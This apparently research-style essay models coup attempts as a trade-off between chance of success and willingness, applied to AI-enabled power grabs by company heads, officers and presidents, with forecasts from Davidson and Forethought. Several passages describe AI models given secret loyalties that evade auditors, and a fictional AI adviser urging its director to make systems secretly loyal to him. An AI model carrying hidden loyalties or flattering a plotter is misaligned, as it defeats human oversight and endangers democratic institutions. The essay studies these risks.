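If their chance of success will slip to 55% next year, the ruler can keep the peace by giving them all of this year's revenue. They get 20 now and keep a threat worth 55% of the remaining 80, or 44, for a total of 64. If their chance will drop to 20%, the same offer is worth only 20 plus 16, or 36, so they strike now. The ruler has nothing more to offer, because they would not believe a promise of later payments that they will be too weak to enforce.

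Forethought expects that once AI can do AI research, the leading project could improve its systems much faster than its competitors and gain a huge advantage. Whoever was about to fall behind would then be in the same position as those officers, and so would actual officers whose government had announced that machines would take over their units. In Sudduth's model, dictators can get away with a limited purge because their officers expect to recover. Officers replaced by machines would not expect to recover, so under the model they should resist sooner.

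However, an officer will not attempt a coup just because it is his last opportunity. With the base-case payoffs and a 60% chance of success, the gamble is still worth less to him than staying put. He acts only if he also expects to be worse off once the opportunity has passed. If he thinks being replaced would leave him at −10, the chance of success he needs falls to 50%, and he tries. A generous pension might therefore prevent a coup, if he believed the government would keep paying it.

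Officers also have no reason to act early unless they see their chance to stage a coup closing. If armies automate as slowly as Steckler expects, a colonel may retire before machines threaten his command, and many officers will not believe the forecasts. A ruler could also automate in small steps without announcing the goal. These are good reasons to expect fewer pre-emptive coups by officers than the model implies.

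Hidden capabilities could make suspicions harder to settle. An army can watch its barracks to see whether a rival is moving tanks, but it can't see whether a company has given its models a secret loyalty, and an honest company would have trouble proving that it hasn't. If people came to think such loyalties were common, they would take little reassurance from finding no evidence of one. Secrecy can also prevent a pre-emptive coup, since nobody reacts to a plot they don't suspect. The danger is greatest when it is widely known that secret loyalties are possible but nobody can check for them.

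### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

There is some evidence that leaders of AI companies reason like this about one another. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They founded OpenAI with several others later that year.

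Musk's main worry was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its head, Demis Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and were discussing a for-profit company to raise it. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk, he demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected in an email reproduced in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*. They reminded him that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that he feared Hassabis might create one. They shared that fear, and so thought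 it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. In the same email, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they answered that the negotiation had shown how important absolute control was to him, and that the structure he wanted could still give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended. Musk replied that they should either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit.

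Musk later sued, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk had wanted total control at first and had promised to reduce it over time. Altman did not believe the promise because, in his experience of startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company. He also described a "hair-raising moment" when the founders asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while controlling it, and Musk said he might pass it on to his children.

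The participants are describing a commitment problem, but the emails are better evidence than the testimony. Brockman and Sutskever wrote the emails in 2017, before the lawsuit. Altman testified while defending his company against a competitor, and Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty. AP reports that Altman and Musk both said they had wanted to keep AGI out of any one person's control, and that each side accused the other of seeking that control. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict concerned a charity's promises and does not establish who wanted to control AGI.

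The fear also seems to have helped create what the founders feared. In July 2026 Musk said that his attempt to offset Google's dominance may have had the opposite effect. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he thought that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow down. Earlier, during the trial, the judge had pointed out to the lawyers before the jury came in one day that Musk was building an AI company himself, despite the risks he described.

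None of this correspondence is about seizing a state. Founding a company to compete with Google is legal, and founders who failed would have lost money and time but not their freedom. If failure were worth −2 instead of −30, with winning still worth 10, the threshold probability of success would be 2/12, or about 0.17, so a person might join such a race and never consider a coup. The emails therefore show that fear of a rival's power can lead influential people to act early when they risk little. They are much weaker evidence that this fear would lead the same people to commit a serious crime.

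A race to build AI could still lead to an attempt to seize power. It might leave one person with exclusive access to very strong AI, and his competitors might then fear him much as Brockman and Sutskever feared Musk in 2017. They would have more to fear than anyone did then, and less time to act. We can only guess whether they would break the law in response.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state came close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They compare the resulting standoff to nuclear deterrence and call it mutual assured AI malfunction. The rivals in this prediction do not overthrow a government, and pre-emption within a country can also stop short of a coup. An official who feared an AI company could try to cut off its electricity or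 chips, and might not need to take power himself.

### When the same fear supports restraint

People who fear a rival's coup have a reason to want protection against all coups, including their own. Forethought appeals to the "veil of ignorance", the idea in political philosophy of choosing rules without knowing what position you will hold. On this argument, a powerful leader who doesn't know who will end up with the decisive AI system should support strong safeguards.

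The two rivals in the example would agree, because without a rule they risk a contest worth −10 to each of them, while a rule that reliably stopped both would leave each with 0. But someone who already thinks he has a 90% chance of taking power expects the attempt to be worth 6, so he would lose by accepting the rule. The argument gets weaker as one person pulls ahead, which is a good reason to settle the rules early.

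Some AI leaders have said publicly that they would accept joint restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to embedding evaluators, that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same, and that Musk had written "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

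These statements suggest that at least some of the rivals would prefer to wait if the others waited too, like the people in the example. They are weak evidence, because it is easy to agree with a proposal. It also seems significant that the firm commitments were to admit evaluators, which a company can do alone without falling far behind. A company that slowed down alone could lose its position, so the commitment problem applies to that part of the proposal. Nor would a promise to develop AI more slowly commit a company to leaving the government alone.

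Restraint is more credible when others can check it. Forethought recommends that developers share information about what their models can do, how the models should behave and how the company is using its computing power. In the example, both rivals would wait if this information lowered each one's estimate of the chance that the other would attempt a coup from 60% to 40%. But the same openness could reveal that a competitor was about to gain a decisive lead, which might prompt a coup attempt. Sudduth's officers see everything their ruler does, and this information leads them to strike if they are strong now and expect to be weak later.

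Openness is therefore safer when nobody is far ahead, which is another reason to share AI capabilities widely, as Forethought recommends. If wide sharing cut each rival's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4, even a rival who was certain the other would try would have a threshold of 0.55, so he would wait without having to trust anyone.

It also helps to set limits on control before anyone has it. Musk reportedly offered to take total control and reduce it later, but nothing would have forced him to reduce it. The other founders refused to give him control. Forethought similarly argues that a leader can remove some safeguards on his way to power, but can't remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service by himself.

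Some evidence from dictatorships suggests that institutions can help reduce the temptation to stage a coup. Bove and Rivera found that a coup was almost seven times as likely in autocracies without an elected legislature as in those with one. They think a legislature lets members of the elite state their demands and bargain with the ruler, which gives the elite less need to plot. The causation could partly run the other way, since a ruler who feels secure can more easily allow a legislature.

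Other scholars whom Sudduth cites add that institutions make a ruler share power only while the elites could punish him for breaking his word. Officers who command human soldiers have that ability. If loyal machines replaced the soldiers, the ruler could keep the legislature open and make the same promises, but his officers would have much less reason to believe them.

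## Whether new means create new motives

A leader who discovers that nobody could stop him may start to want things he had never considered. Finer wrote that such a discovery might itself put officers in the mood for a coup. If he was right, a higher chance of success, $p$, would also lower the attempt threshold, and it would make less sense to ask whether AI changes the ability to stage a coup or the will to stage one.

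But people with better means could attempt more coups without gaining a new motive. They may have been willing all along if the odds were good enough, or people who already wanted power may have worked hardest to get the means. New means create a new motive only if holding power changes what a person wants. Outsiders would see much the same thing in all three cases, a powerful person trying to seize a state.

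### Opportunists

Forethought suggests that many people might be opportunists, who would try to seize power only if they happened to be in a position to succeed. If so, safeguards could work even if a determined plotter might find a way to remove them, because an opportunist would not go to the trouble. Forethought thinks that denying people easy opportunities might prevent most coup attempts.

In terms of the attempt rule, an opportunist's chance of success rises past his threshold while the threshold stays where it was.

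If AI makes coups more likely to succeed, the resulting rise in attempts could be hard to tell apart from growing ambition. Suppose 100 people in different countries each have a 50% chance of success. Five would try at any chance above 40%, 15 would need more than 75%, and the other 80 would need near certainty or would never try. At first, five people attempt a coup and two or three succeed. If AI raises everyone's chance to 80%, 20 people try and about 16 succeed. If AI instead leaves the chance at 50% but makes power so attractive that the 15 now need only 45%, 20 people still try, but only about 10 succeed. The number of attempts is the same, so only the success rate distinguishes the two cases.

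About half of the coups in Powell and Thyne's data failed. Many of those plotters were either less patient than Forethought's opportunists, who wait for a clear opening, or thought they saw an opening that wasn't there. Self-coups fit the idea better. Around 80% of them succeed, according to the scholars behind the Colpus dataset, as we would expect if presidents mostly acted when they were fairly sure of winning. This is weak evidence, because presidents also start with far more power than colonels, and a president who quietly drops his plans may never appear in the data.

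Some opportunists may not think about a coup until they see an opening. The opening does not necessarily give them a new motive, because people can be willing to attempt a coup at certain odds without ever having considered it. If they would have tried last year at the same odds, only their chances of success have changed.

### What power does to the people who hold it

A year of holding power might change someone enough that he accepts a chance to stage a coup he would have refused before. Psychologists have found mixed evidence on whether power changes people in this way.

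The review *On power and its corrupting effects* argues that new means do create new motives. It reports that power makes people feel entitled and that they often don't notice when they violate basic principles of fairness. In brain-imaging experiments, power made people more bothered by receiving less than others and less bothered by receiving more. When powerful participants received more than others, they also showed a weaker response in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps with self-control, especially if they already put themselves first. The review interprets this as weaker restraint of self-interest, which is plausible but uncertain, because the region does many other things.

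Other experiments found little or no effect. *When those who know do share* tested whether power makes people withhold important information that others could use. Its first experiment gave some support to the idea but had few participants, and the later ones did not confirm it. The first experiment gave people power in one setting and measured their behaviour in an unrelated one. This design is common in research on power, but it is a poor model of a president, who would use his power to get more of the same kind.

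*Out of Control!?* describes research suggesting that power amplifies people's existing tendencies, so its effects may differ from person to person. Wisse and Rus, for example, found that people who experienced power behaved more antisocially when focused on their personal selves than when focused on their social selves.

If that is right, power could make a few people more dangerous while hardly changing the average. If holding power made the base-case plotter's feelings about ruling 50% stronger, winning would be worth 15 to him instead of 10, and his threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. Someone who hates the idea of ruling illegally, and values it at −10, would now value it at −15 and still never try. The average of their two values would stay at zero, so an experiment that measured only the average would find no change.

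*Cheating at the Top* distinguishes power, which depends on a person's situation, from dominance, which is a lasting trait, and finds that dominance explains dishonesty more consistently. Dominance also helps people gain power. So when a study finds that leaders take more than their share from a common resource, those leaders may have been inclined to do so before they gained power.

An experiment can put one student in charge of another for an hour, which is very different from commanding an army for ten years. Real power could have a much larger effect, but the penalties for misusing it are also much larger. The experimental results therefore shouldn't be used to calculate how far power would lower anyone's threshold for attempting a coup.

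AI might also change what a leader wants by replacing the people around him. *Out of Control!?* reports that people who experience power empathise less, are less easily influenced by others and are less likely to conform to prevailing norms. A president with human staff still hears some objections, even if he ignores most of them. If he replaced the staff with obedient software, he might hear none, and ideas that colleagues would have laughed at could begin to seem reasonable to him. This effect on motives is speculative.

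Power probably strengthens some people's existing desire for more of it, but the evidence that it turns ordinary people into plotters is much weaker.

### People who go looking for the means

The people who control advanced AI will not be a random sample of the population. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on dangerous personality traits, defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being, or to fail to value it. The essay argues that even if the people in control of the most powerful AI were only about as malevolent as everyone else, there would be a real risk that one of them would behave malevolently. It argues that the true risk is probably higher, partly because malevolence is correlated with gaining and keeping power.

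Psychologists often study such people through the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017), a meta-analysis, found that the three traits are substantially correlated. The review of power's corrupting effects adds that narcissists tend to have a stronger need for power. So the people who most want power may also be unusually willing to manipulate others to get it.

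But someone who is indifferent to other people may have no desire to rule them, and may prefer money or a quiet life. In terms of the attempt rule, indifference removes a reason to refuse without making victory more attractive. The traits also come in degrees, so no clear line separates malevolent leaders from the rest.

Not all dangerous leaders fit this description. Althaus argues that history's most destructive ideologies shared moral certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means necessary. A fanatic may care a great deal about his own people, yet be more willing than a selfish person to risk his life in a coup.

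Ambition can also increase a person's ability to stage a coup, even if they aren't planning one. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson says he would be very surprised if anyone were planning an AI-enabled coup now. He imagines someone who wants to lead the most important AI project in order to change the world. Once in charge, this person wants to protect their position and prevent anyone else from misusing the technology. Each step seems reasonable to them, but Davidson thinks that in history such steps have often led to one person taking complete power.

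Davidson sees early steps of this kind already. On AXRP, he gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said had altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked. Davidson thinks it quite likely that the heads of AI companies will want to increase their influence gradually. He is less confident that any of them would do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, which might be a step too far.

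The rule can represent Davidson's leader in two ways. He might be an opportunist whose threshold stays at 0.75 while decisions he makes for other reasons raise his chance of success from almost nothing to 0.8. Alternatively, the steps might change what he has to lose. A leader who has made enemies while gaining power may fear prosecution or ruin if he steps down, which lowers the value of staying put, $S$. If $S$ falls from 0 to −10, the threshold falls to 0.5, even if his desire to rule has not grown.

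In either case, ability and disposition are correlated across people, even if neither changes the other within one person. Suppose that ten of 100 leaders are ambitious enough to attempt a coup if they had good odds, and that AI gives good odds to ten of the 100. If ambition doesn't affect who gets good odds, we should expect one of the ambitious leaders to get them. If each ambitious leader is five times as likely as each of the others to get them, we should expect between three and four. A forecast that multiplied the share of leaders who are ambitious by the share with good odds would still predict one, and so would miss most of the danger.

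How a state organises its AI development could strengthen this correlation. Gus Docker, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that a single national project with all the talent and computing power would be the obvious place for a coup planner to go. Davidson answered that its leader would more likely arrive with ordinary ambitions. Both could be right, and people choosing the leader who looked only for conspirators would miss the candidates Davidson worries about.

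### Hard cases for the split

In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, Dr Reeves runs a US government project that is close to building superintelligence. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon. When he asks his AI adviser what to do, it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Later, when the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

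An AI adviser could increase a potential coup leader's ability by giving him a good plan, which would raise his real chance of success. Flattering advice might raise only the chance he believes he has. Suppose he will attempt a coup only if he thinks his chance of success is at least 0.75. If his real chance is 0.5 but the adviser convinces him that it is 0.8, he will make an attempt that is as likely to fail as to succeed, even though neither his ability nor his desire has changed. The adviser could also change his disposition by persuading him that a coup is his duty.

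To tell false confidence from a new motive, we could ask whether the plotter would still go ahead if he knew his true odds. Historians can rarely answer that, but companies could test AI advisers by giving a model a fictional plot with known weaknesses and checking whether it reports them honestly and whether it encourages the plotter.

Forethought recommends that developers train models to be truthful and not to mislead people. That would help prevent false confidence, but an honest adviser could still encourage a coup if the odds were good. Forethought also thinks that AI advisers with secret loyalties could give bad strategic advice to their owner's opponents. Such an adviser might persuade an officer to attempt a hopeless coup against the leader it secretly serves.

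Preparation is harder to fit into the attempt rule, because the rule treats a coup as a single decision. Real plotters can prepare, see how things develop and then decide. Suppose preparation has a 30% chance of giving the base-case plotter a 90% chance of success, and otherwise leaves him with a 20% chance. Before he starts, his overall chance is only 41%, far below his threshold. But if he can prepare in secret and give up when things go badly, the opportunity is worth

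$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 30) = 1.8$$

This is better than doing nothing, so he prepares. Now suppose that the authorities might discover the preparation and punish him as severely as they would for a failed coup. Even a 10% risk of discovery makes preparing worse than doing nothing. He prepares only if the risk is below about 6%.

Secrecy can therefore lead more people to prepare for a coup without making power more attractive or changing the chance of success they would require before going ahead. The risk of preparing is best treated as a separate factor. It is lowest for presidents, who can openly ask for loyal systems, and higher for company heads, who have to hide what they are doing. Davidson told AXRP that a company head would face records of the training data, tests by outside users and employees with deeper tools for analysing the model. He may not know until late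 whether he can hide a secret loyalty from all of them, and for most of a period of very rapid AI progress he might conclude that he could get caught.

Entrenchment after victory, in which AI helps a ruler stay in power for much longer, is a capability that makes the prize more valuable. In the earlier example, ending the yearly risk of losing power raised $W$ from 10 to 60 and lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.33. By the definition used here, the would-be ruler's disposition has become stronger, but his tastes have not changed. Even before AI existed, he would have wanted to rule for longer if he could.

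Disposition, as the rule defines it, therefore combines what a person wants with what a coup would bring him. Combining them does no harm when predicting his behaviour, since both affect the odds he will accept, but the distinction matters more for prevention. It is hard to make an ambitious man less ambitious, but developers could lower his reward for winning by refusing to build systems that keep one ruler's aims in force forever.

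The last hard case is the chief executive who becomes a possible plotter for the first time. On AXRP, Davidson called the corporate coup a new kind of risk. When a technology gives a chief executive a realistic chance of seizing a state, the number of possible plotters rises even if nobody's desires have changed. If ten people in a country each have a 1% chance of attempting a coup in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10%. Adding five chief executives with the same 1% chance raises it to 14%.

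The people who gain the means to stage a coup through AI may also differ from those who already had them. Many officers grow up in a tradition that keeps armies out of politics, as Pakistan's commanders did before the 1958 coup. A company founder has spent his career in a world that rewards taking control quickly, but he may also have no experience of violence and strongly want to avoid prison. If company heads turned out to be more willing than generals to attempt coups, the average willingness among possible plotters would rise even though no individual had changed. Someone who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that AI had corrupted people.

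A private force outside the regular army has already produced at least one borderline case of a coup. Filan reminded Davidson of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who began marching towards Moscow and then gave up. He could try because he had his own armed men. But we can learn little from the episode about whether commanding them made him want more power or whether he became a mercenary leader because he wanted it.

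### People who would refuse at any odds

The ability to stage a coup is separate from the disposition to attempt one, and the best evidence is a person who would never attempt a coup, however good his chances. AI could raise his chance of success to 100% and he still would not try. If most people in a position to seize power were like this, better means alone would lead to few extra attempts.

Nobody knows how many such people there are. Almost everyone in a democracy would say they would refuse a chance to seize power, including people who would take it. Past behaviour is better evidence, but few people have ever had a good opportunity and turned it down, as General Mahmud did in Iraq. Even when someone has, an observer can't easily tell whether he refused on principle or because he thought the odds were worse than they looked.

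Personality tests would not settle it either. *Reimagining malevolence* points out that current tests identify the most obviously harmful people, who may not be the most harmful. Many measures of psychopathy count impulsiveness as a key feature, but a psychopath who is not impulsive may do more damage in the long run. Very violent people often end up in prison or dead before they gain much influence. A person who planted a secret loyalty in a model and waited years for the army to adopt it would need patience, which may count in their favor on these tests.

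While estimating the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson suggested that a couple of the uncertain steps might each have about a 40% chance of happening. One of the uncertainties he had just described was whether a company executive would ever decide to do something really egregious. But he was also allowing for checks the world might have put in place by then, so the figure does not measure how many executives have firm principles. He stressed that his overall estimate was "very made up".

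Even a high share of refusers might not be reassuring. Suppose nine in ten possible plotters would refuse at any odds. If one person has the means to seize power, there is a 90% chance that he is a refuser. If 20 people have the means, perhaps because the office changes hands or several companies reach the same level, the chance that all of them are refusers is only about 12%. That leaves about an 88% chance that at least one would be willing at some odds, but the chance of a coup may be lower because those who are willing might still want better odds than they have. Even so, sharing powerful AI among more people is safe only if it reduces each person's chance of success enough to offset the larger number of people who could attempt a coup.

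To refuse to take part in a coup, a person also has to recognise it as one. In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson describes a chief executive who has automated his company's research and fears that the government will take over his technology and use it for something terrible. His AI adviser suggests a hidden rule that would make military robots refuse any government order he found truly awful. He might sincerely see this as a safeguard, but he would already control the army if someone later tried to remove him.

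This man might have refused at once if anyone had asked him to help overthrow the government. He sincerely opposed coups, but he pictured a coup as a dramatic event and never thought he was planning one. Davidson made a similar point about Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, who he said probably have sophisticated justifications for what they do and don't see themselves as the bad guys.

Refusal is therefore more reliable when the forbidden act is specific. A leader who says "I would never stage a coup" can still decide that a hidden rule isn't a coup. "I will never give a military system a loyalty that its owner doesn't know about" is much harder to reinterpret, and other people can check whether he has kept to it.

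## Which change matters more, and what that means for forecasts

Governments can't guard against everything, so it would help them to know whether AI is likely to cause more coups by raising a plotter's chance of success, $p$, or by lowering his attempt threshold. There are at least four serious answers, which differ partly on the facts and partly on what it means for one cause to matter more than another.

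### Four answers

The case that ability matters more is that the wish for power is common and hardly changes, while the means of taking it can change a great deal. Belkin and Schofer argued that every army has officers with grievances, so grievances can't explain why only some countries have coups. Davidson takes a similar view of company leaders, and told AXRP that people who control influential AI systems have "a natural urge" to use them to gain a bit more power. An 80,000 Hours interview with him opens with the remark that democracy has been the exception for most of history, which is what we would expect if people usually took power when they could.

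But Belkin and Schofer compared countries with one another. A motive equally common in all of them could still get stronger everywhere at once. AI might strengthen it by making power more valuable or rivals more frightening.

The argument that the will to stage a coup matters more than the ability starts from how rarely people use the power they already have. The 94 states with coup attempts in Powell and Thyne's data averaged about five attempts each over six decades, although their officers were armed throughout. Around 80% of self-coups succeed, yet most presidents leave office without attempting one. If they hold back because they don't want to rule illegally, better AI won't change much, and forecasters should worry about whatever might change their minds.

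The trouble with this argument is that nobody knows how many of these people held back only because they expected to fail.

A third answer is that ability and disposition multiply, because the number of successful coups is the number of attempts times the share that succeed. On this view, a country is safe if its would-be dictators have no followers or if the people with robot armies are scrupulous. This is close to right, but the chance of success, $p$, affects both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of people who try, because each of them compares $p$ with a threshold.

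The ability and the will to stage a coup might also both change little in the near future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even technology that works. Steckler's bottlenecks in the US military are an example of this slow adoption. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but it also lists ways the danger might not materialise. AI that improves AI might not lead to runaway progress, or the progress might stall in time for laggards to catch up. Competition between companies might also give consumers smarter and smarter models.

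80,000 Hours also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. When asked about all human occupations, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. Tasks and occupations overlap so much that the 69-year gap mostly reflects the researchers' uncertainty.

Whether slow adoption would protect a country depends on the kind of coup. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that secret loyalties would more or less require AI that does most AI research, and that most of his other scenarios need robots that can match human soldiers. Slow progress would delay both. But he thinks today's systems could do a lot of surveillance and online censorship, which would help a leader who was already weakening the checks on his power.

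He also doesn't rule out a coup with a limited force of drones. The regular army could normally take power back from such a force, but might not if the president supported the plotters and pressed the army to stay out. Slow adoption is therefore better protection against a sudden military takeover than against a gradual self-coup.

### Dividing the credit

An invented example shows why it is hard to say that one cause dominates. Suppose every potential plotter has a 0.2 chance of success and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.0. AI then raises the chance to 0.6 and lowers the thresholds to between 0.1 and 0.6.

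| What AI changes | Chance of success | Thresholds | Share who try | Successful coups per potential plotter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5–1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ability only | 0.6 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Disposition only | 0.2 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.1–0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

If only ability changes, the fifth of people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6 try, and 60% of them succeed. If only disposition changes, the fifth with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 try, but only 20% of them succeed. If both change, everyone tries. These numbers are much too high for any real country and only illustrate how the two changes interact.

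The separate effects add up to 0.16, and the other 0.44 arises only when both ability and disposition change. If ability changes first, it adds 0.12 and disposition then adds 0.48. If disposition changes first, it adds 0.04 and ability then adds 0.56. Averaging over the two orders, a method economists call the Shapley value, gives 0.34 to ability and 0.26 to disposition. Ability gets the larger share, but most of each share comes from splitting the 0.44 equally, which is only a convention.

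The ranking also depends on whether we count attempts or successful coups. Each change alone leads a fifth of people to attempt a coup, and the method gives the two changes equal credit for attempts. Ability gets more credit for successful coups only because it also makes attempts more likely to succeed. In this model, ability therefore never gets less credit for successful coups than disposition when both change by the same amount, here 0.4.

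Ability and disposition may not change by the same amount. Suppose presidents in weak democracies already have a 0.8 chance of a successful self-coup, so AI can raise their chance by at most 0.2. Suppose also that their thresholds for attempting one are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.3, where anyone above 1 would refuse at any odds, and that AI lowers every threshold by 0.4. Making success certain would alone produce 0.4 successful coups per president, lowering the thresholds alone would produce 0.64, and doing both would produce 1. Disposition now gets 0.62 of the credit and ability gets 0.38, even though AI has raised ability as far as possible.

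In a well-protected democracy, the ability and the will to stage a coup could both increase greatly with no visible effect. Suppose the chance of success rises tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.2, while the minimum chance that potential plotters require falls from 0.5–1.0 to 0.3–0.8. Nobody tries, because 0.2 is still below every plotter's threshold. If the chance then rises to 0.4, a fifth of the potential plotters try, and observers might blame the last improvement in technology even though the earlier fall in thresholds was just as necessary.

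Company heads and officers in well-protected democracies now have almost no chance of success, so their ability has the most room to grow. A president who would probably succeed already is held back mainly by his threshold for trying, so changes in what he wants or fears matter more. It is hard to know how many presidents are in that position, because the 80% success rate covers only those who tried.

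### Why past success rates mislead

Most people who attempt a coup expect to win, so the historical record overrepresents promising opportunities. Suppose that 100 people have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and that each will attempt a coup only if that chance is above 0.6. The 25 who try have an average chance of 0.7, so about 70% of recorded attempts would succeed, even though the average chance among all 100 people is 0.4.

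The same model shows how the two kinds of change should look in the data. Let the chances be spread evenly between 0 and $b$, and let everyone have the same threshold $t$, which is lower than $b$. Then

$$\text{share who try} = \frac{b-t}{b}, \qquad \text{success rate} = \frac{b+t}{2}$$

A lower threshold for attempting a coup leads to more attempts but a lower success rate, because each additional person who tries is less likely to succeed than anyone who was already trying. Greater ability (a higher $b$) increases both the number of attempts and the success rate.

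Suppose the number of attempts rises from 25 to 40. If the cause is a lower threshold, $t$ has fallen to 0.48 and the success rate drops from 70% to 64%, whereas if it is greater ability, $b$ has risen to 1 and the success rate rises to 80%. More attempts with a higher failure rate would therefore suggest that people had become keener to seize power, or at least more desperate.

This test is unreliable. When everyone has the same chance of success, a lower threshold doesn't change the success rate. Greater ability can also reduce the success rate. Suppose ten people have a 0.85 chance of success, another 90 have a 0.55 chance, and each will try only if their chance is above 0.6. Ten try, and 85% of their attempts succeed. If AI adds 0.1 to everyone's chance, all 100 try and the success rate falls to 68%, though everyone's threshold is still 0.6. People also misjudge their odds, so overconfidence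 could produce the same pattern as a stronger disposition.

There may also be too few coups to measure the difference. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 64% from one of 80% takes about 55 attempts. That many would take about seven years at the average pace since 1950, but about 24 years at the pace of 2003 to 2010, when there were 18 attempts in eight years. AI would also have to play a large part in those attempts. Almost no attempts are on record in established democracies, so forecasters have to reason from the steps a coup there would require.

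### What the published forecasts measure

Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his estimate for AI systems seizing power for themselves. He did not derive the number from a model, but when asked to explain it on the AXRP podcast, he described a series of steps.

He considers some of the steps fairly likely, such as that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI, and that either the government or company heads who face few effective checks will control it. The two less likely steps are that an executive would do something egregious, such as planting a secret loyalty, and that it would work. He suggested a probability of about 40% for each.

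Multiplying them gives 16%. To bring that down to 10%, the steps Davidson considers fairly likely would need a combined probability of about 63%, which is reasonable. He did not do this calculation, so it shows only that his numbers are roughly consistent. He added that the total should perhaps be higher, because a president could also stage a coup. Two separate routes of 10% each would give a total of just under 20%.

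Davidson's 40% estimate for the step in which an executive acts reflects both willingness and safeguards, because he also allowed for checks that might be in place by then. It could mean that 40% of executives would do it and no checks will arrive, or that someone would certainly be willing but checks will arrive in time in 60% of cases. If fear of a rival doubled executives' willingness, the estimate would rise to 80% under the first reading and stay at 40% under the second.

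Whether the plan would work depends mainly on ability. But Davidson included in this step the risk that the AI has hidden aims of its own. That risk could also deter an executive from trying, so the step is partly about will.

Multiplying the two figures is correct if the second means the chance of success for an executive who has decided to act. But suppose it means that secret loyalties are workable in 40% of possible futures, and that executives can partly tell which future they are in. If they act in 70% of the futures where the plan would work and 20% of the others, they still act 40% of the time overall, but the chance of a successful coup is $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$. Because executives are more likely to act when they could succeed, a forecaster who multiplied the two overall figures would get $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ and miss almost half the risk.

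Davidson gave AXRP no time limit for his estimate. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, released in July 2025 as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, he put the risk for the United States at about 10% over the next 30 years. He put the risk from existing political trends, without AI, at about 2%, so AI accounts for about eight of the ten percentage points. His reasons were fast technical progress, unregulated companies and a poorly constrained president. These all concern means and obstacles, and none requires leaders to become more ambitious.

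He gave no figure for five years. He said he would see no risk over so short a period if AI couldn't speed up AI research. But he couldn't rule out that companies would automate this research within three years, that a few people would control superintelligent systems a year later, and that a seizure of power would follow a year after that.

Davidson thinks the risk will probably appear and be settled within about four years, after which well-designed AI systems throughout the government and the army could make a coup almost impossible unless most people wanted one. If the whole 10% risk fell within those four years, it would be about 2.6% a year, compared with about 0.35% a year if it were spread evenly over 30 years. The higher figure is close to the worldwide rate of successful coups between 1950 and 2010, assuming 150 states. For those four years, the United States would be about as exposed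 as the average country was in that period, when many countries were dictatorships.

Other forecasts cover broader events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia already are, and the typical expert expected the total to stay about the same. For a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies on the list would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

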